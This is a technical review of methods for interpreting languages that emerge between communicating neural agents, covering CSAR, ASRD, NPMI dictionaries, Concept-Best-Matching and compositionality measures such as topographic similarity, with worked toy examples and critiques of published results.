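2. **Select.** For each run f and meaning m, calculate the mutual information between the presence or absence of f and the presence or absence of m, using the formula given for speaker consistency but with logarithms to base 2. Add the pair with the highest score to the list of morphemes.
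3. **Ablate.** Delete the run and its meaning from the records that contain both.
4. **Repeat.** Recalculate the scores on what remains, and continue until no symbols or no labels are left. A pair's score can fall in later rounds but never rise, which keeps accidental matches among the leftovers from moving up the list.

In language A, symbol 1 occurs in half of the records, and red occurs in the same half, so

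I(1; red) = ½ log₂ [ ½ / (½ × ½) ] + ½ log₂ [ ½ / (½ × ½) ] = 1 bit.

The first term comes from the records that contain both, and the second from those that contain neither. The pairs 2 and blue, 3 and circle, and 4 and square also score 1 bit. The whole message 13 scores only 0.81 bits with {red, circle}, and 1 scores 0 with circle. If CSAR selects 1 and red first, the records become 3 {circle}, 4 {square}, 23 {blue, circle} and 24 {blue, square}. The other three correct pairs still score 1 bit, and after four rounds the records are empty.

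The formula can also give a high score to pairs that never occur together. Symbol 1 never occurs with blue, but that pair also scores 1 bit because knowing whether one is present tells you whether the other is. An investigator should therefore accept only pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance.

Language B shows the weakness of a greedy search, which takes the best option at each step and never reconsiders. The best pairs are again 3 with circle and 4 with square, at 1 bit each. After CSAR deletes them, the records contain only 1 and 2, each once with red and once with blue, so every remaining pair scores 0. The four whole messages would have accounted for colour as well as shape, but CSAR has already broken them up. Boldt and Mortensen tried searches that could revise earlier choices, but these took impractically long. There are n! possible orders in which to select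 n candidates, which is more than three million for ten candidates.

### How well CSAR does where the answer is known

Boldt and Mortensen first tested CSAR on artificial languages generated from known morphemes. They varied the difficulty by adding synonyms, meaningless filler symbols, overlapping units and other complications, and gave each language 50 or 500 messages. They scored each method by F₁, which combines precision (the share of the method's units that were correct) with recall (the share of the correct units that it found). CSAR averaged 0.79 when a unit had to be exactly right. The best rival, an older machine-translation method that matches words between languages, averaged 0.38. With credit for near misses, the averages were 0.90 for CSAR and 0.73 for the rival. In most of its errors, CSAR found a correct unit but added or left out a symbol or label. It did worst with few messages,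 with overlapping units, and with forms that carried several meanings at once.

Its advantage was much smaller when the task was only to find the pieces. Boldt and Mortensen compared it with Morfessor, a program that sees only the messages, and its exact score was 0.87 to Morfessor's 0.83. A program without access to meanings can evidently do well if a language is made of recurring pieces joined together.

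CSAR found many units in human language that an English speaker would recognise. It matched a final "ed" with the past tense and "re" with the prefix when given English words split into letters. When given image captions and labels for the objects in each picture, it found that "bicycle" and "bike" both refer to bicycles, that "stop sign" is one unit, and that "skier" combines a person and skis. It also matched "Member States" with the single word "Mitgliedstaaten" in paired English and German sentences. The matches lower down its lists were less reliable. For example, it paired a final "s" with "boy", probably because it had already used up part of the correct form in an earlier round.

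### Five emergent languages

Boldt and Mortensen then applied CSAR to five languages that agents had developed. In two, the senders received objects as lists of attributes. In the other three, they saw pictures of coloured shapes and had to indicate one picture, a set of pictures with something in common, or a general concept that the receiver had to recognise in different pictures.

| What the agents described | Units found | Average symbols per unit | Synonymy | Polysemy |
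|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects with 4 attributes of 4 values | 223 | 3.07 | 1.52 | 0.58 |
| Objects with 8 yes/no attributes | 156 | 2.08 | 1.91 | 0.62 |
| Single pictures | 1,124 | 1.76 | 2.99 | 1.64 |
| Sets of pictures | 396 | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.74 |
| Concepts | 351 | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.95 |

Units averaged between 1.5 and 3.1 symbols, so reading these languages one symbol at a time would have been a mistake. Synonymy is the entropy of the forms used for a given meaning, so a synonymy of 2.99 bits corresponds to about eight equally common ways to express the same thing. Polysemy is the entropy of the meanings of a given form, so a polysemy of 1.64 bits corresponds to about three equally common meanings per form.

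All five languages had more synonymy than polysemy, though only narrowly in the last. Boldt and Mortensen attribute this to how the agents are rewarded. If a form has two meanings, the receiver may pick the wrong object, but having two forms for one meaning does not reduce the reward once the receiver has learned both. This fits the simple signalling games described earlier, where synonyms could persist, but five languages are too few to establish a general pattern.

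The length of CSAR's lists is a reason for caution. Sixteen words would be enough for four attributes with four values each, yet CSAR lists 223 units. For the single pictures, which involved only five shapes and six colours, it lists 1,124. Some of the surplus may be real synonyms, but some is probably residue from earlier deletions. In the single-picture language, symbol 29 appears on its own with seven different meanings: ellipse, rectangle, triangle, grey, green, white and yellow. Since the formula also gives a high score to a symbol that is unusually rare with a meaning, the list does not show whether 29 is more or less common than usual with ellipses.

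Nobody can score these lists, because nobody knows the true morphemes of an emergent language. Researchers can still compare methods, and the methods disagree. On the three picture languages, Morfessor's units averaged about seven to eight symbols, while CSAR's averaged fewer than two. These averages are not quite comparable, because CSAR's gives more weight to common units and Morfessor's doesn't. Even so, the two programs split the emergent languages very differently, although they scored almost the same on artificial ones.

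To check the pairs CSAR finds, an investigator can shuffle the labels among the messages, as in the test for signalling, and run CSAR again. There is little reason to trust a pair from the original data that scores no higher than the best pairs from the shuffled data. Stopping CSAR early also helps, since it generally selects its most reliable units first.

### Positions that stay constant

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) looks for fixed positions rather than recurring runs. ASRD groups messages by the value of one attribute, so that all messages about red objects form one group, and looks for positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. If there are several such positions, it treats them as a combination. It then discards positions that have the same symbol in all groups, since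 these cannot distinguish one value from another.

In language A, the messages about red objects are 13 and 14, so ASRD finds that a 1 in first position means red. It finds the other three meanings in the same way. In language B, the messages about red objects are 13 and 24, which have no symbol in common, so ASRD finds no rules for colour, though it still finds the rules for shape.

Vanderplaetse and colleagues tested the method on ten senders per condition, using two sets of images. The first set showed two simple shapes, such as a filled circle and a cross, in one of four spatial relations. The agents did poorly, with average accuracy between 24% and 36%, depending on how the researchers processed the images. In the version with the lowest accuracy, seven of the ten positions in a message never changed. The other three held the sequence 10-10-10 when the two shapes were different but both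 filled. ASRD needed the label "both filled" to find this rule, and the researchers had derived that label from the individual shapes and added it to the list.

ASRD found no rule for the spatial relation in that language, and the researchers conclude that the messages contained no information about it. They may well be right, given how badly the agents did, but the absence of a rule isn't enough to show it. ASRD also finds no rule for colour in language B, even though every message there identifies the colour.

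The second set consisted of photographs of people, animals and round objects such as pizzas and wheels, with 96 attributes. The agents were right 94–95% of the time on this set, but the structure of their messages had almost no relation to the listed attributes. ASRD found between 12 and 25 rules per sender. For one sender, each rule linked a single attribute value, such as "skateboarding", to a combination of symbols spread across most of the message. Vanderplaetse and colleagues describe this language as largely holistic, which means that the parts of a message have no meaning on their own. So few rules could hardly explain how the receivers identified so many photographs, so the messages probably also carried information that was not among the 96 attributes.

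ASRD is brittle because it requires exact constancy. If a sender puts the right symbol in the right place 99% of the time, the chance that 100 messages all have it there is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and with 1,000 messages it is practically zero. More data therefore makes a true rule harder to find. ASRD also finds no rule when a sender alternates between two synonyms for red, because neither symbol is constant, even if the receiver understands both perfectly. This could be common, given the synonymy that CSAR found. ASRD would also miss a word that moves from one position to another, but CSAR would not, because it counts a run wherever it occurs.

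For the shape pictures, Vanderplaetse and colleagues reduced the problem by generating 100 images for each combination of shapes and relation, then dropping any message that made up less than 15% of a sender's messages for that combination. This removes occasional slips but can also remove real variation. If a sender used seven synonyms equally often, each would make up 14.3% of its messages, and the rule would drop all seven. A less strict rule would accept a symbol that appears in, say, 95% of the messages for a combination, provided it is much rarer elsewhere.

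### Meanings the investigator has to list

CSAR and ASRD both choose from meanings that the investigator has listed in advance. In the caption data, the labels covered objects but not rooms or weather, so CSAR paired "kitchen" with ovens, "bathroom" with sinks and "snow" with skis. An English speaker can easily spot these errors, but nobody already knows an emergent language, so a wrong entry of this kind would look as convincing as a right one.

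The colour words missing from language B have a similar explanation. Symbol 1 there means "red circle or blue square". If the investigator adds that as a label, CSAR pairs it with 1 at a full bit, and ASRD finds that every message in the group begins with 1. But few people would think to list it, and listing every possible property becomes impossible as the number of objects grows. Four objects allow only 14 yes/no properties that are true of some objects but not all, while the 4,096 objects in the boundary experiments allow about 10¹²³³.

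Harris's scheme needs no list, which is its one advantage over the other two methods. Ueda and colleagues point out that boundaries appeared in their agents' messages regardless of the attributes people had defined. No one yet knows what, if anything, those boundaries mark.

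## Building a dictionary and trying it on the receiver

A dictionary of an emergent language pairs pieces of messages with human concepts. CSAR and ASRD derive these pairs from records of what the sender observed and sent. Other methods score each pair separately or choose the best set of pairs as a whole. An investigator can test any of these dictionaries by composing messages from it and checking whether the receiver responds as expected.

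### Scoring one pair at a time

Normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) measures how strongly two particular events go together, such as the symbol 1 and a red object. It builds on a measure that Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms Mutual Information and Lexicography*, proposed for finding associated words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", in large bodies of text. For a piece of a message f and a meaning m,

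PMI(f, m) = log₂ [ p(f, m) / (p(f) p(m)) ]

NPMI(f, m) = PMI(f, m) / (−log₂ p(f, m)).

The first line compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. The division in the second line scales the result from −1 (they never occur together) through 0 (they are independent) to 1 (neither occurs without the other).

In language A, symbol 1 and red each occur in half of the records, and always together. PMI is therefore log₂ [ ½ / (½ × ½) ] = 1, and dividing by −log₂ ½, which is also 1, gives an NPMI of 1. In language B, symbol 1 occurs with red in only a quarter of the records, so PMI is log₂ [ ¼ / (½ × ½) ] = 0, and NPMI is also 0.

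| Pair | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and circle | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and red | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and blue | −1 | 0 |
| 13 and red circle | 1 | 1 |
| 13 and red | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A dictionary of B's symbols would have words for circle and square but none for colours, whereas one of its whole messages would cover everything. The scores for 1 and blue also show an advantage over the formula in CSAR, which gave that pair a full bit in language A.

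In the last row, message 13 always describes something red, but it scores only 0.5 with red because half of the red objects get another message. Two equally common synonyms for red would also score 0.5 each, so a strict threshold would exclude both. But a message that appears once, in a situation that occurs once, scores a perfect 1, so an investigator should also require a minimum number of examples.

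A dictionary of whole messages needs an entry for every message, so it can't translate one that nobody has recorded. The entries can also be vague. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, labelled each message from a photograph game with the kind of object it most often described. Across 12 broad categories, these labels had an F₁ of 0.643. Only 23% of messages had more than 90% of their photographs in a single category.

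### Choosing the best set of pairs

Scoring each word-concept pair separately can assign the same concept to several words and leave other concepts with none. *Concept-Best-Matching* (Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, 2024) instead pairs words (here, single symbols) with concepts one-to-one. It counts how often each word appears in messages about each concept, then chooses the pairing with the highest total count.

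Suppose x appears in 10 messages about red things and 9 about blue things, while y appears in 8 about red and 1 about blue. Taking the highest count first would pair x with red and leave y with blue, for a total of 11. Pairing x with blue and y with red gives 17. With 17 words and 17 concepts there are about 356 trillion possible pairings, but the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. It adds words to the pairing one at a time and reassigns earlier ones where that raises the total.

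To get a score between 0 and 1, Carmeli and colleagues take the number of words or concepts in each record, whichever is larger, add these numbers up over all records, and divide the total count by the result. With one record per object, each of the four correct pairs in language A has a count of 2, so the score is 8/8 = 1. In language B, 3 with circle and 4 with square still count 2 each, but 1 and 2 each appear once with red and once with blue, so they contribute only 1 each and the score is 6/8 = 0.75. Pairing 1 with red and 2 with blue gives the same total as the reverse. The algorithm returns one of the two anyway, so the colour words in the dictionary are guesses.

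Carmeli and colleagues tested the method on agents that had to describe what a set of targets had in common, such as being red triangles. One dataset had 17 concepts for pictures of shapes, and the other had 50 for artificial objects. In the main experiments, the receivers were right 63–92% of the time, but the matching scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.73. One sender used only 18 words for the 50 concepts, so most concepts had no word of their own, yet its receiver was right 86% of the time.

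In another experiment, the agents had a far larger vocabulary than they needed. They reached 99% accuracy, but their 1,000 four-word test messages contained 3,899 different words for 17 concepts. The best pairing of words with concepts accounted for only 46 of the 4,000 word uses. Small samples inflate the scores, and Carmeli and colleagues found that scores settled only above about 500 records.

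Another measure, adjusted mutual information (AMI), shows whether a dictionary of whole messages is likely to work, though it doesn't produce one. Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, use it to compare messages M with concepts C:

AMI(M, C) = [ I(M; C) − E ] / [ max(H(M), H(C)) − E ],

where E is the mutual information to expect if the same messages were dealt out among the concepts at random. The correction matters because a sender that never repeats a message has the highest possible mutual information, even if its messages are random strings. A and B both score 1 if each object appears many times. The size of the correction depends on what counts as random, and *Improved mutual information measure for classification and community detection* (2019) argues that AMI uses the wrong model of chance.

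Mu and Goodman found that AMI varied greatly between games. When the sender described a single coloured shape, the receivers were right 97–98% of the time, but AMI was only 0.04 because the sender used many different messages for the same kind of shape. AMI was 0.59 when the sender had to describe a set of targets, and 0.66 when the two agents saw different examples of the same concept. With photographs of birds, the figures for the same three games were 0.05, 0.17 and 0.26.

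A language can do well on AMI and badly on word matching, as B would. In *CtD*, Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) trained agents on images of QR codes that each encoded five attributes. The agents were right 98% of the time, and their language had an AMI of 0.94 but a matching score of 0.17. Whole messages corresponded closely to the descriptions, but individual words corresponded poorly to the attributes. The same paper reports perfect matching scores on two other datasets, after the agents had first learned a word for each concept separately. This training method can help design a readable language, but it can't be used to read one that already exists.

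### A game about neighbouring numbers

In *Speaking Your Language*, Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary with NPMI and used it to send messages to the receiver. AMI and Concept-Best-Matching do not involve the receiver.

The game arranges the numbers 0 to 59 in a row in random order. The receiver sees the whole row, while the sender sees only five neighbouring places, with the target number blanked out. The sender sends three symbols from an alphabet of 26, and the receiver has to pick the target from five candidates, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Because the sender cannot see the target, it has to describe the target's position, for example as "two places to the right of 18".

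The blank is normally in the middle of the sender's view. Near an end of the row, the view cannot extend far enough on one side, so the blank is off-centre. The sender can then tell that the target is first, second, second to last or last. Lipinski and colleagues trained 16 pairs of agents, which learned to play with more than 90% accuracy.

The researchers then applied two algorithms to the messages. One treats each message as a unit. It counts how often the message occurs with each of the four end positions and with each number in each place relative to the target, then calculates NPMI for each pairing.

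The other looks for messages made of two parts, a number and a position:

1. Count how often each single symbol and each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs with each number in the sender's view, wherever that number stands.
2. Calculate NPMI and keep the pieces that score above a threshold. For example, 0 2 might turn out to mean 18.
3. Find the messages that contain such a piece and remove it. If the message was 7 0 2, this leaves 7.
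4. Count how often the leftover piece occurs with each position of the number relative to the target, and calculate NPMI again. A high score suggests that the leftover piece names that position.

The algorithm does all this both with and without regard to where in the message a piece occurs, since 0 2 might mean one thing at the start and another at the end. Lipinski and colleagues give sample entries, including these:

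| Message | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 11 11 11 | The target is first in the row |
| 0 11 11 | The target is second |
| 18 18 18 | The target is last |
| 12 16 14 | 15 is immediately to the left of the target |
| 15 in first place | The number named is two places to the left of the target |
| 0 2 in the last two places | The number 18 |
| 8 14 in the last two places | The number 30 |

To test a dictionary, the researchers drew entries from it at random, created situations that those entries described, and sent the resulting messages to the receiver.

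| Messages sent | Average accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed messages for the four end positions | 90% | 94% |
| Whole messages naming a number and its position | 36% | 37% |
| A number piece, with 0 in place of the position piece | 22% | 28% |
| A number piece with a position piece | 30% | 78% |

The fixed messages worked almost as well as the sender's own, but they make up only about 1% of the messages in these languages. The 78% in the paper's summary is the best result for composed messages. The average was 30%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so most composed messages failed. The algorithm also found position pieces in only about a quarter of the agent pairs.

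Based on the rise from 22% to 30%, Lipinski and colleagues conclude that the method identified the position pieces correctly. This is convincing for the pairs that did well but not for the rest. The comparison is also flawed because the agents use 0 in their own messages, as in 0 11 11, so a receiver may have taken it as part of the message rather than as a blank.

The 22% is surprisingly low if the number pieces mean what the dictionary claims. Suppose a receiver learned only that 18 was within two places of the target. That leaves four possible places for the target, and the wrong candidates are random numbers from the whole row, so usually only one candidate would fit. A receiver that used this information fully would be right about 90% of the time. Either the receivers could not use a number piece without a position piece, or many of the entries were wrong.

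The researchers also tried nine NPMI thresholds and six limits on how many numbers a piece could stand for, and chose the settings that gave the highest translation accuracy, so some of that accuracy may be luck. The effect on the 90% is probably small, but the 78% is more likely to be inflated because it is the best pair's result under the best settings. Choosing the settings on one set of trials and reporting the accuracy on another would be safer.

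### What the receiver's answers add

NPMI describes what the sender does. A strong correlation can be a by-product of the sender's network, as in the matrix games, or can come from things that occur together, as when CSAR paired "snow" with skis. If an investigator composes messages and the receiver repeatedly picks the objects they describe, the messages must be guiding its choices. The investigator can also try combinations that the sender never used.

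A dictionary can score above chance even when some of its entries are wrong. Suppose an investigator tests the dictionary that Concept-Best-Matching might produce for language B, with 1 for red, 2 for blue, 3 for circle and 4 for square. The composed messages for the two circles, 13 and 23, work. But 14, meant as "red square", makes the receiver pick the blue square, and 24, meant as "blue square", makes it pick the red one. The dictionary scores 50% where chance is 25%, although its colour entries are no better than guesses. Scoring shape and colour separately shows this, because the receiver gets the shape right every time and the colour right only half the time.

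The candidates should also separate the possible meanings of a message. If "snow" might mean skis, the receiver should choose between snow without skis and skis without snow. The same approach could settle an inconsistency in the paper by Lipinski and colleagues. In their list of entries, 7 means that the number named is two places to the right of the target, but in their worked examples the number is two places to the left. An investigator could send 7 0 2 and offer the receiver a choice between the number two places to the left of 18 and the one two places to the right.

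### When a composed message fails

The simplest explanation for a failure is a wrong dictionary entry, but the receiver might also misunderstand the sender's own message for the same situation. An investigator should therefore send the sender's message first. If the receiver understands that message but not the composed one, either an entry is wrong or the investigator combined the entries incorrectly.

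An entry can also be right in some messages and wrong in others. Lipinski and colleagues compare this to the English verb "pilot", which goes with planes but not with cars, and suspect that the pieces they combined at random broke similar rules. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018), the paper that introduced context independence, acknowledges that such context dependence is normal in human languages too. An investigator can look for it by replacing one piece at a time in real messages. In language B, this would show that 1 needs two entries, "red" before 3 and "blue" before 4.

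Some languages, such as the sum-and-difference language that Kharitonov and Baroni built, combine their pieces in ways that a dictionary cannot capture. Lipinski and colleagues say that NPMI cannot analyse such messages.

Mu and Goodman tried to learn such rules from examples. They trained a small language model to imitate the sender's messages for each basic concept, such as red or triangle. They then trained another model to turn a message for red and a message for triangle into the sender's message for red triangles, without requiring it to join the two end to end. They did the same for "or". They then used the models to generate messages for combinations that were not in the training data and sent these to the receiver, which had to decide whether each picture fitted the description.

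With the models' messages, the receivers were right 65% of the time in the game about sets and 70% in the game where the agents saw different examples, compared with 50% by chance. With the sender's own messages for the same concepts, they were right 86% and 84% of the time. Reusing the sender's message for the most similar concept scored only 56% in both games, so the models had learned something about how the language combines meanings. But what they learned is not easy for a person to read. In one language, the message for yellow triangles looked like the messages for yellow and for triangle joined together, while the message for green triangles contained nothing from the message for triangle. A program can therefore learn to use a language, at least partly, without producing a dictionary that people can use.

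The messages may also have no stable meaning. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (2024) proves that agents in a game can tell targets from distractors perfectly well even if the inputs that share a message have nothing in common.

Even a dictionary that passes every test may work for only one pair of agents. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) paired senders and receivers from different training runs in 90 combinations. On average, the messages raised accuracy by only 0.001, and in 51 of the combinations they lowered it, because the receivers took the symbols to mean something else.

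## Measuring whether messages mirror the structure of what they describe

Several measures quantify how systematic a language is as a whole without translating it. They all compare the structure of the messages with the structure of the objects described, but they rest on different assumptions about how the parts of a message combine.

### Topographic similarity

The most widely used measure is topographic similarity (TopSim), which Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby proposed in 2006 in research on the evolution of language. It tests whether similar objects get similar messages.

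1. For every pair of objects, measure how much they differ, for example by counting the attributes on which they differ (the Hamming distance).
2. For the same pairs, measure how much their messages differ. The usual choice is the edit distance, the smallest number of symbols to insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists, which compares the ranks of the distances rather than their sizes.

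The four objects of the example languages make six pairs.

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edits in A | Edits in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In language A, the two lists are identical, so TopSim is 1. In language B, the four 1s in each list share rank 2.5 and the two 2s share rank 5.5. These ranks are 1 below and 2 above the average rank of 3.5. The products of the paired deviations add up to −6. Dividing by 12, the sum of the squared deviations in either list, gives a TopSim of −0.5.

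B gets this score even though it follows a rule and identifies every object. Of the 24 ways to assign the four messages to the four objects, 8 score 1 and 16 score −0.5. A random assignment therefore has a one-in-three chance of a perfect score, so TopSim means little when there are so few objects.

Trained agents usually score much lower than 1. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 363 kinds of object described by attributes such as having a tail or wheels. The agents succeeded 92–98.5% of the time, but their TopSim was only 0.13 to 0.26, depending on how long the messages could be.

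### Measures that assume more about the parts

TopSim does not specify how messages should resemble each other. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, introduced two measures that do. Positional disentanglement (posdis) assumes that each position in a message is about one attribute, as English puts the colour first in "red triangle". For each position j, the investigator finds the attribute a₁ that has the most mutual information with the symbol sⱼ there, and the runner-up a₂, and calculates

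posdis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₁) − I(sⱼ; a₂) ] / H(sⱼ),

where L is the number of positions. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) assumes that order is irrelevant, as in "cats and dogs". It uses the same formula, but replaces sⱼ with the number of times a particular symbol occurs in the message, and averages over symbols instead of positions.

In language A, the first symbol carries 1 bit about colour and nothing about shape, and the second does the reverse, so posdis is 1. In B, the second symbol again contributes 1, but the first contributes 0 because it carries no information about either attribute on its own, so posdis is 0.5. Bosdis is also 1 for A and 0.5 for B.

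Tree reconstruction error (TRE) comes from Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*. The idea is to rebuild the messages from parts and record how far the result misses. The investigator must already know how each input is put together, for example that a red circle consists of red and circle, and must choose a composition function ∗ and a distance δ. A program then looks for a vector η for each element that brings the rebuilt messages as close as possible to the real ones:

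TRE = (1/n) min Σᵢ δ( mᵢ, η(colour of i) ∗ η(shape of i) ),

where n is the number of inputs. Low values mean more structure, unlike in the other measures. For messages made of symbols, Andreas used a linear function, which multiplies each vector by a learned matrix and adds the results. The distance was the sum of the absolute differences between real and rebuilt symbol counts at each position.

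TRE is 0 for language A. In B, the program can rebuild the second symbol from shape alone. The first symbol is 1 for red circles and blue squares and 2 for the other objects, and no sum of a colour part and a shape part produces that pattern. The program does best by putting half a 1 and half a 2 in first position every time, for an error of ½ + ½ = 1 per message.

A small change to A shows how much depends on these assumptions. Suppose the sender puts shape first for the red square (41) and the blue circle (32), without changing what any symbol means.

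| Measure | Language A | A with mixed order | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopSim | 1 | undefined | −0.5 |
| posdis | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| bosdis | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| TRE (linear) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

TopSim is undefined for the mixed version because every pair of messages is now two edits apart, and a correlation can't be calculated when one set of values is all the same. Only bosdis still reflects the symbols' fixed meanings. Chaabouni and colleagues also built miniature languages to show how the metrics can differ. Two of these languages had the same TopSim of 0.75, but one had a posdis of 0.79 and a bosdis of 0.13, while the other had a posdis of 0.43 and a bosdis of 1.

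### Choosing distances and features

In *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, Guo (2019) trained agents to communicate how many objects of each kind were in a set, such as three of kind A and two of kind B. The receiver had to rebuild the set in one game and select it from several candidates in another. Guo compared the resulting languages with random messages and with an artificial compositional language that had a separate symbol for each number. The table gives TopSim for two measures of distance between sets, using edit distance between messages in both cases.

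| Language | Hamming distance | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Emergent, rebuilding the set | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Emergent, selecting the set | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Random | −0.04 | 0.01 |

Hamming distance counts only whether two numbers differ, so two and four are equally far from one. This suits the compositional language, where replacing any number with any other takes one edit. Euclidean distance also counts how much the numbers differ, which suits the emergent languages because their messages changed gradually. For sets with five objects of kind B, the message was "tthh" with none of kind A, "thhh" with one, and "wwww" with five. Neither distance is wrong, but switching between them reverses the ranking of the languages. The scores also depend on how distance between messages is measured. When Guo replaced edit distance with a measure of shared symbols and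 pairs of symbols, the compositional language scored only 0.61 with Hamming distance.

The choice of features can also reverse a ranking. If an investigator describes the objects by shape and by whether symbol 1 of language B applies to them, instead of by shape and colour, B gets a TopSim of 1 and A gets −0.5.

In real experiments, researchers have to choose what counts as a message's meaning. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), a study of agents that forage for items together, explicitly defines the meanings as the items' positions and scores.

 

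Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, calculated TopSim in two ways for the same kind of agents, using photographs of faces. It was 0.28 when they compared the photographs by a neural network's encodings and 0.13 when they compared them by labelled attributes.

A code that people would find easy to read can also get a low score. In one game that Lazaridou and colleagues ran with images of simple solids, the sender used five messages, which sorted the objects perfectly by colour. TopSim was only 0.06, because the list of features also included shape, location and floor colour, none of which the messages described.

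### Rules that the measures miss

All these measures work best when the meaning of a message is the overlap of the meanings of its parts. For example, "blue circle" describes anything that is both blue and a circle. Human language often combines meanings in other ways, as in "good cook", which describes someone who cooks well but who may not be a good person.

*Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi, 2020) tested seven measures on nine artificial languages for 25 colours and 25 shapes. One language worked like A, two had no structure, and six followed more complicated rules. One of these six used "not box" in place of a word for "circle", and another mentioned only the attributes that the receiver needed. TopSim, posdis, bosdis and context independence picked up only the simplest of these rules, such as negation and word order.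 Only TRE with a linear function gave good scores to all six.

TRE is not a general solution, though. The linear version misses the rule for colour in language B, as the calculation above shows. A more flexible composition function could capture that rule, but Andreas proves that with no restriction on the function, TRE can be 0 for any language in which each input has its own description. The function can look up the right message for each description. When Korbak and colleagues used a small neural network as the composition function, even random languages got a low error.

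TopSim can also be low for a compositional language with ordinary variation such as synonyms, homonyms or free word order, according to *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025). That paper compares languages developed by people and by language models, and reports separate measures of each kind of variation. Gilberti and colleagues found that most of their emergent languages had a lower TopSim than human verb forms, but one that scored 0.507 was within the human range. A language can therefore score well below 1 and still be as structured, by this measure, as some human languages.

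### Do structured languages generalise better?

Researchers are interested in these scores in large part because they expect structured languages to generalise to combinations the agents never met in training. For example, someone who knows the words for "blue" and "circle" can describe a blue circle without having seen one.

Chaabouni and colleagues tested this with agents that had to rebuild objects from messages, holding back 10% of the possible combinations. They compared training runs within each of 141 settings, and found a significant correlation between test accuracy and at least one of TopSim, posdis and bosdis in only four. Most settings had at most ten runs, and with ten runs a correlation must be about 0.8 to pass their threshold, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. Stronger evidence comes from a setting with many more successful runs, where TopSim ranged from 0.11 to 0.64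 and posdis from 0.02 to 0.72 among languages with over 98% accuracy on new combinations.

With two of those languages, the agents were more than 99% accurate on new combinations, but one language had a posdis of 0.70 and the other 0.05. To test how much the receiver could learn from each symbol, the researchers kept one symbol of each three-symbol message and shuffled the other two between messages. With the first language, the receiver got one attribute right 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other attribute right 68% of the time from the second symbol alone. With the second language, it got neither attribute right more than 8% of the time from any single symbol. Posdis had correctly described how the languages divided information among their symbols, even though the agents did equally well with both.

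At least for posdis, high scores were a better guide to generalisation than low ones. Across all settings, 90% of languages with a posdis above 0.5 gave agents over 80% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for TopSim. Part of this gap may come from pooling the settings, because agents generalised badly when there were few possible inputs, whatever their language, and TopSim tended to be higher when agents had fewer possible messages.

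Kharitonov and Baroni explain why structure need not help. Instead of training a sender, they taught receivers two ready-made languages for objects with two attributes of 31 values each. One language gave each attribute its own symbol, and the other was their sum-and-difference language. The table shows accuracy on new combinations of values.

| What the receiver had to produce | One symbol per attribute | Sum and difference |
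|---|---|---|
| The two attribute values | 97% | 8% |
| Their sum and difference | 6% | 97% |
| Another arithmetic mixture of the two | 0% | 0% |

Receivers generalised when each symbol matched one of the answers they had to give, so a language that looks tangled to the investigator may be what the task requires.

Other experiments did find a strong link between TopSim and accuracy on new objects. Rita and colleagues suspected that receivers were memorising their training examples, which spoiled the feedback to the sender. They therefore replaced the receiver after each update of the sender, and stopped training each new one before it began to memorise. Accuracy on new objects rose from 58% to 95%, and TopSim from 0.22 to 0.39. But a change in training that improves both does not prove that one causes the other. With photographs, accuracy improved without a matching rise in TopSim. In the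 hardest game with faces, the same change raised accuracy from 39% to 69%, while TopSim went from 0.32 to 0.30.

*On the Correspondence between Compositionality and Imitation in Emergent Neural Communication* (Cheng, Rita and Poibeau, 2023) reports the highest correlation, 0.83 between TopSim and accuracy on new objects across 30 pairs of agents. All 30 pairs played the same game, with six attributes of ten values each, and their TopSim ranged only from 0.26 to 0.43. Posdis, the best predictor in the experiments by Chaabouni and colleagues, had a correlation of 0.29.

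The amount of training data may explain much of the conflict. Chaabouni and colleagues trained their agents on 90% of all combinations, and in the larger settings many pairs of agents already generalised almost perfectly. Cheng and colleagues used about 1% of the combinations available for training, and their agents rebuilt only 57% of new objects without error, so better languages could score noticeably higher. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports a similar pattern during training. Regularity correlates strongly with generalisation at first, but the correlation disappears once a language is regular enough to generalise reliably.

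There is more agreement that structured languages are easier for newcomers to learn. When Chaabouni and colleagues trained new receivers to understand existing senders, the correlation between TopSim and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers of the original design but only 0.35 for a different type of network. It may therefore be lower still for a human investigator.

### What a score can support

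A score describes the form of the messages, relative to the features and distances used to compute it. For example, a high posdis for colour and shape means that each position mostly carries one of those attributes. A dictionary that lists symbols by position should then work well, while a high bosdis suggests using a dictionary that ignores order. If all the scores are low, the investigator may have chosen the wrong features, or the language may combine its parts in a way that none of the measures assumes.

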